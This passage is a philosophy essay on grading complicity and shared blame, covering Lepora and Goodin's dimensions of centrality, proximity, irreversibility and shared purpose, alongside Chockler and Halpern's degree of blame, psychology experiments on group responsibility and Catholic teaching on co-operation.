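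The figure of 1/6 assumes that the actual result is known. For an agent who doesn't know what will happen, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility she should expect her act to have. In their example, only one of ten marksmen has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame, like centrality, looks forward from the moment of action, so the two can be compared.

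| Act | Centrality | Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Firing as one of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Firing as one of four marksmen whose guns each fail one time in ten | 0.0009 | 0.25 |
| Voting in favour as one of eleven, the others being equally likely to vote either way | 0.25, or 0.39 if her own vote is settled | 0.40 |
| Selling the rifle when a single rival would have sold it with probability 0.95 | 0.05 | about 0.5 |

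The measures give the same result when exactly one person can make the difference and nobody knows who it is, but different results when several people would each have been enough. Adding marksmen makes centrality fall towards zero, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of four marksmen about a quarter, which is close to what most people would say without calculating.

The dealer's figure in the table follows their treatment of two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. A dealer with one rival waiting is in Suzy's position. Being replaceable still lowers his responsibility, but how much depends on the number of rivals, and the near certainty that they would step in lowers it little further. With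 twenty rivals waiting, his degree of responsibility would be 1/21.

Chockler and Halpern don't present their "blame" as moral blame. They point out that it omits the agent's intentions and available alternatives, both of which they think a moral verdict needs. The numbers also depend on how one describes the situation. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that an act can be a cause of an outcome in one model but not in a closely related one, and that the definition of cause doesn't determine which model is right. He regards this as an advantage, because people then have to argue about what the world is like. Centrality is open to the same kind of dispute, since somebody has to list the ways the wrong might have happened.

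*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues 2025) surveys several further measures. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees developed one for effects that come about in several parallel ways. Roughly, it ranks causes by how many of those ways they belong to. Suppose a proposal needs three votes, A has two votes, B and C have one each, and all vote in favour. A and B together are enough, and so are A and C, but B and C are not. A belongs to both sufficient pairs, so A is more of a cause than B or C. In the 11 to 0 election, every voter belongs to the same number of possible majorities, so each would get an equal share of 1/11. A rifle that another dealer would have sold isn't part of any of the ways in which the killing actually came about, so being replaceable doesn't reduce the seller's contribution. This matches the common reaction to his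 excuse better than centrality does. However, the measure is based on what actually happened, while Lepora and Goodin want one that can guide people beforehand.

Alex Kaiserman's proposal concerns shares in a joint cause. As Baron and colleagues explain it, he thinks an event either is or isn't a cause of an outcome, but some causes contribute more than others. Similarly, Alice either is or isn't one of the people surrounding a tree, but she can contribute more to the surrounding than Bob does. Kaiserman measures each contribution by how close it comes to being enough for the outcome. When lightning starts a forest fire, the lightning comes close to being enough and the oxygen in the air doesn't, since forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. By this standard each of the four marksmen makes a large contribution, because his shot alone would kill nine times in ten. Replaceability again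 makes no difference to the score. But anyone who supplies a precondition is still likely to score low, because the precondition alone is usually far from enough. A rifle alone is far from enough for a murder, so most of the contribution is assigned to the man who decides to use it.

These disagreements lead Carolina Sartorio to argue, in *More of a Cause?* (2020), that causation only appears to come in degrees. Her summary, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, uses the example of a bean dish. The cook takes black beans because they are the first in the cupboard, though any other beans would have done. The recipe also needs a little cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The beans contribute more if the standard is how close an ingredient comes to being enough for the dish, and the cilantro contributes more if the standard is how close it comes to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled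 way to choose between these standards, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask which ingredient contributed more. Some philosophers hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war, and Sartorio concludes that they need another argument if she is right about causation.

Baron and colleagues agree with her and explain how people could still differ in blame. They use Sartorio's example of three people who each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid ends up polluting the water, all of Y's evaporates, and all but a drop of Z's evaporates. One can say that X is more to blame than Z because X was more of a cause of the pollution. Baron and colleagues find it at least as good to say that X caused more pollution, which needs only a yes-or-no notion of cause and a quantity of pollution.

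*It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (Goh, 2023) replies to Sartorio, and *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) replies to both papers. Illari and colleagues accept that different measures of causal contribution give conflicting answers, but deny that this makes degrees useless. For example, nutrition researchers disagree about how to score a diet, but their scores still help people eat better. Similarly, a patient with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know which of a dozen causes mattered most. However, Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility, which is the use that matters here.

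Centrality can come in degrees even if causation doesn't, because it is a ratio of probabilities, and whether an act is necessary on a given path can be a yes-or-no matter. But Sartorio's puzzle still arises for blame. A marksman scores 0.0009 on necessity and 0.9 on sufficiency, and Lepora and Goodin have to explain why blame should follow the smaller number. The best explanation available to them is that morality should guide action, and a person deciding what to do needs to know what depends on her. That is a good reason to use necessity when deciding whether to act, but less clearly a reason to use it when judging how much blame the act carries. The framework would be more convincing if it also gave sufficiency some weight in judging blame.

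### How people assign responsibility in groups

Psychologists have tested how people judge such cases. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, by David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan (2013), proposes that people judge a team member by two things. These are criticality, which is how important the member seems for the result before anyone acts, and pivotality, which is how close the member came to making the difference once everyone had acted. Centrality is nearer to criticality, because Lepora and Goodin calculate it in advance.

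Illari and colleagues review this experiment together with related ones from 2012 and 2023. Participants read about teams in contests such as a quiz or a cooking show, and rated each member's causal contribution to the team's result from 0 to 100. In some contests every member had to score highly, and in others one high score was enough. When one was enough, participants rated each of three high scorers lower than a lone high scorer. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give 1/3 to each of the three and 1 to the lone scorer, and Illari and colleagues report that a model of this kind closely predicts the ratings. Lagnado is an author of both the review and several of the experiments, but the pattern held across a range of contests.

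So people do discount a contribution that others made redundant, but if they follow Chockler and Halpern's formula, they discount it far less than centrality does. Suppose four cooks each have a nine-in-ten chance of a high score in a contest where one high score is enough. They are in the same position as the four marksmen, and each has a centrality of 0.0009.

When an outcome has many contributors, a middling rating of one contribution need not mean that the participant was unsure. One experiment in O'Neill and colleagues (2022) described businesses that dumped waste, and varied how many there were and whether one business was enough to contaminate the water. Participants rated each business as less of a cause when there were more of them, but their confidence did not fall. Some were 100 per cent confident that a business was a weak cause. Baron and colleagues cite the same research as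 evidence that a middling rating shows only uncertainty, because participants gave middling ratings with low confidence and extreme ones with high confidence, but Illari and colleagues read it differently. O'Neill and colleagues also found that uncertainty accounts for some of the middling ratings.

Kominsky and colleagues (2015) studied people's judgements about a prize that depends on a die and a coin. When winning takes both a six and heads, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. When either is enough and both come up, the usual result across several studies is that people rate the more probable event as the stronger cause. Centrality matches only the second pattern. If either a six or heads wins the prize, the player wins with probability 7/12. The heads are necessary in 5/12 of cases and the six in 1/12, so their centralities are about 0.71 and 0.14. If the prize takes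 both, each is necessary whenever the player wins, so each has a centrality of 1. People seem to give extra weight to the less likely event in this case, and centrality does not include that weight.

These ratings don't directly measure blame. Illari and colleagues say that causal judgements often feed into blame, but in a complicated way. They cite experiments in which people's ratings of how much an agent caused an outcome depended on what the agent intended and foresaw. Lepora and Goodin assess intention and foresight separately from centrality. A low rating for a redundant cook therefore shows only that discounting for redundancy is a familiar idea, not that a redundant arms dealer deserves little blame.

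Outside the laboratory, blame does not always spread evenly over the people who share responsibility. *Mapping Responsibility Attribution in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2025) analysed the accusations organisations made against one another in the public inquiry into the 2017 London tower block fire, which killed 72 people. Responsibility was diffused across the network of accusations, but blame ran through a few pivotal actors. The most notable was the government department then in charge of building regulations, which linked other parties' accusations far more often than its number of connections would suggest. An organisation can be pivotal in this pattern of accusations even if the fire did not depend on anything it did. The study fits theories of blame avoidance, in which parties under threat accuse others to protect themselves, and this is a reason for caution about inferring an organisation's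 causal share from the amount of blame it attracts.

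## Proximity, irreversibility and timing

Lepora and Goodin use proximity to account for how uncertain a wrong still is when someone contributes to it, which centrality leaves out. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, they define proximity as an act's place in the chain of causes leading to the wrong. An act is more proximate when the wrong depends on fewer further choices and chance events. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* points out that, in an assassination, firing the rifle is more proximate than procuring it.

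Physical distance does not affect proximity. Oderberg (2017), in *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, uses the word in much the same sense. In his example, Victor sets up a roadblock so that a terrorist can plant a bomb. The roadblock may be far from the explosion and weeks ahead of it, but Victor's help is still highly proximate because so little can go wrong after it.

Lepora and Goodin treat proximity as relevant to complicity because every later choice or chance event makes the wrong less certain, and they think this reduces the contributor's responsibility. If five more things must happen after a contribution, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the wrong occurs is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If only one such step remains, the chance is 80 per cent.

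The number of steps is a poor guide to this probability. Five steps that are each 99 per cent likely leave a 95 per cent chance of the wrong, while a single step that depends on a coin toss leaves 50 per cent. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) shows that an earlier act can even be riskier than a later one, using figures that fit the sale of a gun. Suppose a dealer sells a gun to a gang, which will give it to a marksman with probability 0.95 and to a bad shot with probability 0.05. The marksman would kill the target 95 per cent of the time, the bad shot only 5 per cent. The sale therefore creates a risk of death of about 90 per cent. If the gun goes to the bad shot, he creates a risk of only 5 per cent by firing it, though his is the last act in the chain.

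### Does centrality already count this?

Proximity does not affect centrality on Lepora and Goodin's formal definition, because the overall probability of the wrong cancels out of the ratio. Suppose the rifle dealer, whose centrality is 0.05, sells to a man who is not certain to kill once armed but has five steps still to come, each with a probability of 0.8. The chance of a killing is then 0.33. Multiplying this by the dealer's centrality gives about 0.016, the probability that his sale makes the difference between a killing and no killing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure that probability directly, so centrality and proximity can be two factors of one quantity.

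Lepora and Goodin also describe centrality more loosely, as depending on the size of a contribution and the probability that it will be essential to the wrong. Someone could read that as the probability that the wrong both happens and needs the contribution. A sole supplier with five steps to come would then have a centrality of 0.33 instead of 1, and reducing his blame again for lack of proximity would lower the figure to 0.11. The formal definition is better because it avoids this double counting.

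Uncertainty is the only reason Lepora and Goodin give for counting proximity, so very little of their case for it remains once probability is taken out. Proximity could still matter separately if another person's free choice between the contributor and the wrong had special significance, as many people think it does. Anglo-American criminal law contains an "autonomy doctrine", under which a second person's free and informed act generally breaks the connection between the first person's act and the harm.

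### Killing through another person

Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that another person's free choice between an agent's act and the resulting harm does not in itself reduce the agent's blame. He compares two cases. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, intending him to take revenge and knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge but freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

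Blomberg's argument starts from the claim that people directly control very little. When Stringer shoots, he directly controls only the movement of his finger, and a bird might still fly into the path of the bullet. When he talks to Omar, he directly controls only the movements of his lips and tongue. In both cases he acts in order to bring about Mouzone's death, foresees roughly how it will happen, and causes it in that way. Blomberg concludes that if this is enough to make Stringer fully to blame for the killing when he uses a gun, it is also enough when he tells Omar the truth.

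Blomberg holds that Stringer and Omar are both fully to blame, and he rejects the idea that more blame for one man means less for the other. He accepts that Stringer may not have "killed" Mouzone in the ordinary sense of the word, and claims only that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had.

One objection is that a person is a less dependable instrument than a gun. Omar, for example, might notice a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that some people are very predictable, and that agreements and chains of command make them more so. Besides, a murderer who kills with an absurdly complicated machine is no less responsible just because the slightest disturbance would have stopped it. His responsibility depends on whether he could foresee that it would work.

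Blomberg makes the same point against a moral version of the autonomy doctrine. If Stringer had instead framed an innocent Mouzone with fabricated evidence, a US court could convict him of instigating murder, whereas telling the truth would be no crime. Yet in both cases he might have intended the same death and foreseen it equally well. Blomberg accepts that the doctrine may be sensible legal policy, since courts judge after the event and can't easily establish what the first person foresaw.

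The best defense of proximity is that Lepora and Goodin can accept all of this. Blomberg sets the probability at 0.8 in both cases, which removes the difference in probability that proximity is supposed to measure. Outside such examples, people seldom know how others will choose as well as Stringer does, and a contributor usually takes a smaller risk than the person who finally acts if several strangers still have decisions to make in between. But Lepora and Goodin can't reduce a contributor's blame for each intervening person and then reduce it again for the uncertainty those people create.

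Bazargan-Forward gives a reason to distinguish earlier from later actors that does not depend on probability. He imagines an employee who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal who takes it for a ride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners. She also wrongs the employee, because she uses his mistake for an end he rejects and so makes him answerable for the damage. The employee does not wrong her in a comparable way. The later actor therefore does worse, even if both took the same risk.

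This argument supports ranking the two in the same order as proximity would, but it doesn't support blaming the employee less. Bazargan-Forward says explicitly that what the vandal does to the employee doesn't make the employee's own conduct less bad. The argument also doesn't help Stringer, who wants Omar to do exactly what Omar does. It applies best to reluctant or careless contributors, and even then it increases someone else's blame without reducing theirs.

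### Irreversibility

An early act can weigh heavily if it locks in what follows. Lepora and Goodin introduce irreversibility for acts that are far from the wrong in the causal chain but still strongly influence whether it happens. For example, a legislator might cast the deciding vote for a law that obliges officials to expel a minority, and that later parliaments will find almost impossible to repeal. Many people must act after him before anyone leaves the country, but their steps have become almost automatic. If five people must act, and his vote raises the probability that each will do so from 80 to 98 per cent, the chance of the expulsion rises from 33 to about 90 per cent.

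Those figures also show that proximity and irreversibility overlap. If proximity is the probability that the wrong will occur, it already includes the effect of irreversibility. Irreversibility is needed as a separate correction only if proximity is a count of the remaining steps, because that count would make the legislator look less important than he is.

"Irreversible" can mean that nobody can undo the act, or that nobody can undo its effects. Telling a fraudster a password is irreversible in the first sense, but the account's owner can cancel the effect by changing the password. A lender who calls in a loan to a militia reverses the loan, but not the training it paid for. Publishing the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible in both senses once other people have copied them.

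Lepora and Goodin's reasoning favours the second sense, because an act locks in a wrong through its effects. A shopkeeper who sells poison may be unable to get it back, but the buyer can still pour it down the sink, so the sale has not locked in the poisoning. Whether the contributor can undo the act still matters, because a lender who can call in a loan can still prevent the wrong, and failing to do so may be a further contribution. The permanence of the harm itself is assessed separately, as part of the badness of the wrong. Death's irreversibility, for example, is part of what makes murder so bad.

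### Repeated acts and acts after the event

Temporality concerns when a contribution occurs in relation to the wrong. Lepora and Goodin's précis, *On complicity and compromise*, also lists the frequency of a contribution among the factors that affect its grade. Frequency can matter a great deal when each contribution is small. Suppose a company makes twelve monthly deliveries to a militia, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would not otherwise happen. The chance that at least one delivery does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Assessing the deliveries as a series already takes their frequency into account, so frequency should not raise the company's blame a second time.

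Lepora and Goodin count some acts that follow a wrong as contributions because many wrongs are part of a continuing practice. Condoning one beating, for example, may help keep the practice going and so contribute to later beatings.

John Gardner, a legal philosopher, argues that people should drop the idea of complicity "after the fact". A woman who hides a murderer from the police can't contribute to the murder, because it is over. She contributes to a second wrong, evading justice, which the murderer is still committing, so her complicity is not after the fact. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) allows that companies that profit from cheap infrastructure built by slave labour may compound the original wrong, but he warns that it can be misleading to think of this as complicity.

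Gardner's analysis fits Lepora and Goodin's causal test better than the phrase "after-the-fact" does, and it affects the grading in practice. The woman's blame comes from how bad it is to escape punishment for murder, not from how bad murder is. If she promised beforehand to hide him, and he killed partly because he was counting on her, she also contributed to the murder, but through the promise. The two approaches give much the same result for a continuing practice. Someone who conceals one bribe in a long series acts after that bribe and before the next, so the concealment can contribute to the next one.

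### The Catholic grading of co-operation

Catholic moral theologians graded involvement in wrongdoing long before Lepora and Goodin did. Oderberg defends the theologians' system and argues that it doesn't depend on religious belief. The system uses four distinctions, most of which closely resemble ones in Lepora and Goodin's framework.

| Distinction | What separates the two kinds | Closest idea in Lepora and Goodin | Effect on Oderberg's verdict |
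|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or material | Whether the helper intends the wrong to happen | Shared purpose | Formal co-operation is always wrong |
| Immediate or mediate | Whether the helper carries out part of the wrong or only supplies means or conditions for it | Co-principal or contributor | Immediate co-operation is always wrong |
| Proximate or remote | How few significant causal steps lie between the help and the wrong | Proximity | The more proximate the help, the stronger the reason it needs |
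| Indispensable or dispensable | Whether the wrongdoer could easily manage without the help | Centrality | The more indispensable the help, the stronger the reason it needs |

The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Cooperation with Evil* likewise describes formal co-operation as sharing another person's wrongful intention, and adds that some other forms of co-operation are acceptable or even morally required. Oderberg holds that mediate material co-operation can be permissible under the principle of double effect, a set of conditions for acts with both good and bad results. The help must be a normally innocent kind of act, such as holding a ladder or handing over keys. The helper must not gain by means of the wrong, and must have a reason serious enough to justify the help.

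Oderberg's system mainly tests whether someone may help, while Lepora and Goodin also ask how much blame the help carries even if it was right overall. The two would also rank some cases differently. Suppose a gang threatens a locksmith's family, and he opens a vault for them that nobody else could open, though he could have refused. A neighbour who wants the robbery to succeed holds a ladder that the gang could have propped against the wall. On Oderberg's view, the neighbour's help is formal and nothing could justify it, whereas the threat might justify the locksmith's. Lepora and Goodin also count the neighbour's purpose against him, but they consider the size of each contribution too. The locksmith's is far larger, so he could end up with more pro tanto blame.

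The source of a helper's reward can also change Oderberg's verdict. In one of his examples, Tom gives Vincent money for a boat to use in people-trafficking, and Vincent will pay him back double from the proceeds. Oderberg rules this out because Tom would be using the trafficking as a means to his own benefit. If Vincent repaid him from an honest business, that particular objection would no longer apply. Proximity, centrality and irreversibility would be the same in both versions, so they can't account for the difference.

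The Catholic scheme also treats Stringer's conversation with Omar as seduction rather than co-operation. Oderberg's *The Ethics of Co-operation in Wrongdoing* (2022) distinguishes a co-operator, who assists with a wrong, from a seducer, who leads someone into a wrong he had not yet decided to commit. It classes praise or concealment after the event as "comfort", and treats both seduction and comfort as ways of sharing the wrongdoer's guilt. Lepora and Goodin would class both Stringer and an arms dealer as contributors. On Gardner's analysis, someone who merely comforts a murderer shares in a later wrong, if any, not in the murder.

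Even the shared word "proximate" can lead to different results, as *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) shows. The owners of several companies objected to a US law that required them to provide employees with health insurance covering certain contraceptives, which the owners believed destroyed embryos. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour because they sincerely believed that providing the cover was immoral. Oderberg thinks the court should have examined whether that belief was reasonable. Taking the owners' view of the contraceptives as given, he classifies their help as material, mediate and dispensable, since employees could easily have obtained the contraceptives in other ways. But he also calls it relatively proximate, because the owners would be paying for a specific, identifiable kind of behaviour rather than into a general fund, as taxpayers do. He concludes from this proximity and the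 gravity of the supposed wrong that they should not co-operate, despite heavy fines for refusing.

Lepora and Goodin would probably give the owners a much lower grade. The payment has low centrality because other sources are available. A doctor must also still prescribe the contraceptive, and an employee must choose to use it. Paying for something specific makes it easier to see what the money is for, but doesn't remove either choice.

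## Planning role, responsiveness and shared purpose

Two people can contribute equally to a wrong, at the same distance from it, and one can still seem more to blame because she helped to design it or wants it to succeed. Lepora and Goodin account for this with three more dimensions. Planning role is whether the contributor helped to form the plan behind the wrong. Responsiveness is how far she adjusts her conduct to make the plan work. Shared purpose is how far she shares the wrongdoer's wrongful aims. Planning role and responsiveness count towards the size of her contribution, while shared purpose is scored separately.

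### Plan-makers and plan-takers

A plan-maker helps form the plan, and a plan-taker follows a plan that others have made. Lepora and Goodin compare plan-takers to price-takers, who may resent a price but pay it anyway. Plan-takers differ in how they regard the plan. Suppose three clerks help a government draw up deportation lists. One adopts the plan as a guide to her own decisions, so she looks for names her superiors have missed. Another accepts it as settled without making it her own, and processes the names she receives. The third merely complies because she would otherwise lose her job, and she stops whenever nobody is checking.

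Some of the ten forms of involvement determine a person's planning role. Conspirators are plan-makers by definition. Co-operators and colluders need not be, since a robber can adopt someone else's plan. Collaborators are typically plan-takers. Lepora and Goodin describe most Vichy collaborators as following Hitler's plan without affecting its content, though some did so enthusiastically. A person can also make a plan without enthusiasm, as when a staff officer drafts an invasion plan that he privately considers a crime.

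People guilty of complicity simpliciter may be either plan-makers or plan-takers. Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with two nuclear scientists. One helps formulate the plan to build a bomb, while the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit in producing weapons of mass destruction, but the planner contributes in a way the technician does not.

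The planner does not necessarily contribute more overall. Lepora and Goodin acknowledge that a plan-taker can be absolutely essential to carrying out a plan. If only the technician can make a vital component, but a dozen colleagues could have drafted the plan, his centrality is much higher than the planner's. It is also doubtful whether the planner is only a contributor. If he and others agreed to build the bomb, and the agreement was itself wrong, he is a co-principal in a conspiracy. He is most clearly just a contributor if he advised on the plan without joining the agreement.

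Lepora and Goodin think a person's stance towards the plan matters because of what it causes and what it reveals about her attitude to the wrong. The causal reason is stronger, because a planner influences what everyone else does. A single design decision might make the bomb ten times as destructive. Planning is less reliable as evidence of attitude, as the staff officer's case shows. Anything it does reveal about a person's aims should count only under shared purpose, so that it isn't counted twice.

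### Responsiveness

People who make or adopt a plan usually try to make it work by watching one another and adjusting. If a getaway driver sees that a road is blocked, she moves the car, and the robbers leave by another door when they see her move. People who only accept a plan respond to the plan but not to one another. Lepora and Goodin describe them as doing exactly what it requires, sometimes even when they can see that this will defeat its larger purpose. A driver who only accepted the plan would wait at the agreed corner even if she saw police there.

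Responsiveness can also be one-sided. Lawford-Smith observes that clothing companies respond to what shoppers buy because their profits depend on it, but that shoppers don't seem to respond to the companies in the same way.

A responsive contributor can make a wrong considerably more likely. Suppose one step in a plan goes wrong one time in five, and the plan then fails unless somebody fixes the problem. If a contributor does only what the plan requires, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If she would also notice and fix half of these problems, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to treat her responsiveness as part of her contribution. But if we have already counted the extra ten percentage points in the size of her contribution, we should not blame her more for being responsive as well.

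Responsiveness can reflect either a shared purpose or an employee's wish to do the job well. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, points out that someone who intends an end will, if rational, stand ready to promote it and adjust the means as circumstances change. A contributor who keeps adapting to save a robbery therefore probably wants it to succeed. But the nuclear technician might work through the night to correct a flaw in the specification out of professional pride, without caring whether anyone ever builds the bomb.

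### Sharing a purpose by degrees

People often act for several purposes at once. A contributor may share one of the wrongdoer's purposes but also have others that would have led her to do the same thing, so it may be unclear whether she acted from the shared one. Lepora and Goodin therefore treat shared purpose as a matter of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists its three parts as overlap (how much of the wrongdoer's purpose the contributor shares), strength (how strongly she holds it) and guidance (how far it guides what she does).

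The three doctors who might supply a wife with pills to keep her husband asleep show how the parts of shared purpose work. The doctor who is her lover shares her purpose, cares about it strongly and writes the prescription because of it. If he also sold prescriptions to anyone who paid, and would have sold her this one even if she were a stranger, the overlap and strength would be the same, but the shared purpose would guide him less. The doctor who is a researcher shares her means but not her purpose, and the doctor who does it for a large fee shares neither.

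All three are complicit on Lepora and Goodin's view, and their professional misconduct is a separate wrong that they commit themselves. The paid doctor knows as well as the lover does that the wife will drug her husband, and the husband is harmed just as much even though this doctor has no interest in the affair. If complicity required a shared purpose, people could avoid it by being indifferent to what their customers did.

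Lepora and Goodin consider contributors who approve of the wrong and share its purposes "even worse" than those who only know what they are contributing to. Disapproving of the wrong does not reduce blame below the minimum, because, as Lawford-Smith reports, Lepora and Goodin regard a negative attitude towards wrongdoing as the moral default. A doctor can't lower his blame by feeling disgusted as he signs the prescription. Lepora and Goodin also hold that good intentions do not cancel pro tanto blame.

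Lepora and Goodin use purpose to grade complicity, not to define it. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* therefore misreads them when it groups them with Kutz as philosophers who base complicity on intentional participation.

### Which purpose has to be shared

How much two people's purposes overlap depends on how one describes what the wrongdoer is trying to do. The wife's goal is an evening with her lover, and she drugs her husband to get it. Suppose a friend shares her goal, hoping the affair will make her happy, and drives her to the doctor despite being appalled by the pills. If only goals count, the friend shares more of the wife's purpose than the researcher, who wants the husband drugged but doesn't share her goal. That seems backwards, because the wrong is drugging the husband, and the friend doesn't want that to happen.

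It would be better to count overlap only with the parts of the plan that make it wrong. The researcher would then score highly. Oderberg's system gives the same result, since it treats help as formal co-operation when the helper intends the wrong to happen. This rule also prevents innocent goals from adding to blame. Suppose a robber needs money for his daughter's operation, and the shopkeeper who sells him a mask also wants the girl to recover. The shopkeeper shares the purpose he cares about most, but that is no reason to blame her more. Lepora and Goodin's wording supports the rule, because they speak of sharing the wrongdoer's wrongful purposes. But they contrast the researcher's overlap in means with an overlap in purposes, so it is unclear whether they would give the overlap in means any weight.

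Collins and de Haan (2021) illustrate the same problem in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* with a case of three siblings who all intend to protect their youngest sibling from a bully. Two tell the bully off, but the oldest beats him up, which the other two did not expect and would not have endorsed. Collins and de Haan object that Kutz's principle would make all three to blame for the beating, though not to the same degree, because violence is a foreseeable way of pursuing their shared goal. If only shared wrongful purposes count, the two who told the bully off did not have one.

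Shared purpose is harder to judge when the wrongdoer also believes that the project is good. Suppose that a health official has women sterilised without their consent because he sincerely thinks this will reduce suffering, and that a nurse who assists him agrees. Neither wants to do wrong. If sharing a wrongful purpose meant sharing a wish to do wrong, the nurse would not share one with the official, and nor would the sincere supporters of many terrible projects. It makes more sense to ask whether the two share an aim that is in fact wrong, and they do, because both want to sterilise women without consent. This reading also fits Lepora and Goodin's view, which ties a contributor's blame to the badness of the wrong and not to the blameworthiness of the person who commits it. The official's sincerity may partly excuse him, but it doesn't make the sterilisations less bad.

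On this reading, another nurse who thinks the programme is monstrous but assists for the money scores lower on shared purpose than the colleague who thinks she is doing good. Many people would consider the mercenary nurse the worse of the two. Lepora and Goodin accept that ignorance of a moral standard can excuse a contributor, and by their threshold the sincere nurse bears no blame if she could not have known better. If she should have known better, she meets the threshold and her sincerity adds to her blame. They could still blame the mercenary nurse more by giving her a higher score for responsibility, which they allow may come in degrees. The framework needs an adjustment like this wherever contributors believe in what they are working for, as many staff of AI developers do.

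### What a person is to blame for, and how much

Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of a person's blameworthiness (what she is to blame for) from its degree (how much she is to blame for it). If she breaks a promise, the scope might be just breaking that promise. The degree depends on factors such as whether she intended to break it and whether she could have foreseen, when she made it, that she would.

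When a group does harm, each member might be to blame only for her own part, for some of what the others do as well, or for all of it. Collins and de Haan think this depends on how far the members share intentions and influence one another, and how far they know this about one another. Two people who plot a murder face to face and carry it out together may each be to blame for the whole of it. Employees of a large company who only want a salary, and whose employer keeps them ignorant of the harm it does, are each to blame for much less of what the group does.

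Shared intention therefore widens the scope of each person's blame, because what each person does partly reflects the will of the others. It does not by itself raise the degree of blame, which depends on the person's own conduct and state of mind. Someone could be extremely blameworthy for her own part in a genocide without being to blame for anyone else's.

Lepora and Goodin seem to hold the getaway driver fully responsible when a gunman shoots a guard, even though she agreed to a robbery without violence. Collins and de Haan's account handles this case better. The shooting could fall outside the driver's scope if she didn't intend it, had no reason to expect it and could not have prevented it. They also give a reason to care about planning role. A looter who runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting has a wider scope than one who slips into shops that others have broken open,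 because he influences what the others do. A planner who directs others would likewise be to blame for more of their conduct than someone who only follows directions.

Separating scope from degree also shows that shared purpose is ambiguous, because having a bad purpose is different from sharing one. A doctor might hate the husband and prescribe the pills hoping to ruin the husband's health, which the wife does not want. This doctor shares the wife's purpose no more than the paid doctor does, yet he is plainly worse. Lepora and Goodin say that acting on a wrongful purpose is blameworthy whether or not anyone shares it, and they could treat his attempt to harm the husband as a separate wrong. Collins and de Haan's distinction gives a simpler answer. The doctor's malice raises the degree of his blame, whereas an intention he shared with the wife would widen its scope.

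Collins and de Haan show that scope and degree are not completely independent. Their example is Willing Willy, a man who goes along with whatever his group does because he wants to belong. In one case he steals a wallet with others and is to blame for the whole theft. In another he contributes to a genocide but has so little connection with the other participants that he is to blame only for his own part. It would be bizarre to find him equally blameworthy in both cases. On their account, the overall harm sets a range of possible degrees of blame, and facts about the person's own agency determine where she falls within it. The range might be 1 to 20 for the theft and 2,000 to 3,000 for the genocide, though they admit these numbers are invented.

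The lower limit for the genocide is hard to accept because it would make a typist who knowingly but reluctantly types one routine letter for the government responsible at least a hundred times as blameworthy as the most enthusiastic thief. Lepora and Goodin avoid this result because in their framework blame depends on both the badness of the wrong and the size of the contribution, so a tiny part in a terrible wrong can carry less blame than a large part in a smaller one.

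### Rival standards

Lawyers and philosophers have not settled what state of mind complicity requires. In Bazargan-Forward's survey, some insist that the helper must have the purpose that the crime succeed, others think knowledge is enough, and others let the requirement vary with the crime. American courts have also disagreed. According to a history Girgis quotes, the Supreme Court accepted knowledge as sufficient in 1870, Judge Learned Hand rejected that view in 1938, and the Supreme Court implied in 1947 that knowledge was sufficient before ruling the other way in 1949.

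Girgis argues that knowledge is too low a standard. In his example, a cashier named Cassius sells a hammer to Brutus, having reason to believe that Brutus will use it to break into Caesar's palace. Cassius only wants to please his supervisor and is not disposed to promote the break-in. Girgis thinks Cassius may be morally to blame, and perhaps guilty of some lesser offence, but that it would be wrong to convict him of breaking and entering. This is a strong objection to a law that convicts helpers of the same crime as the perpetrator, but it has little force against Lepora and Goodin, who can call Cassius complicit and still blame him far less than Brutus.

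Girgis's own proposal is a greater challenge to Lepora and Goodin. He thinks that an accomplice must intend the other person to form or keep a plan to commit the crime, and must not intend or expect that plan to fail. Two doctors might sell the wife her pills. One fills in the prescription when she asks and doesn't care whether she later changes her mind. The other notices that she is having doubts and talks her out of them because he wants her to come back every month. Neither shares her purpose, but the second doctor wants her to go on having it, and this makes him worse. Lepora and Goodin can count his encouragement as a larger contribution, but their measure of shared purpose leaves out his wish that she keep her plan.

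Bazargan-Forward also describes other explanations of how one person becomes responsible for another's act. Sanford Kadish suggests that helpers extend their wills to what others do. Daniel Yeager holds that helping is morally different from doing, and that helpers are liable for creating a risk and not for the harm itself. Yeager's view is close to a reading of Lepora and Goodin's framework as a way to grade contributions to the risk of a wrong.

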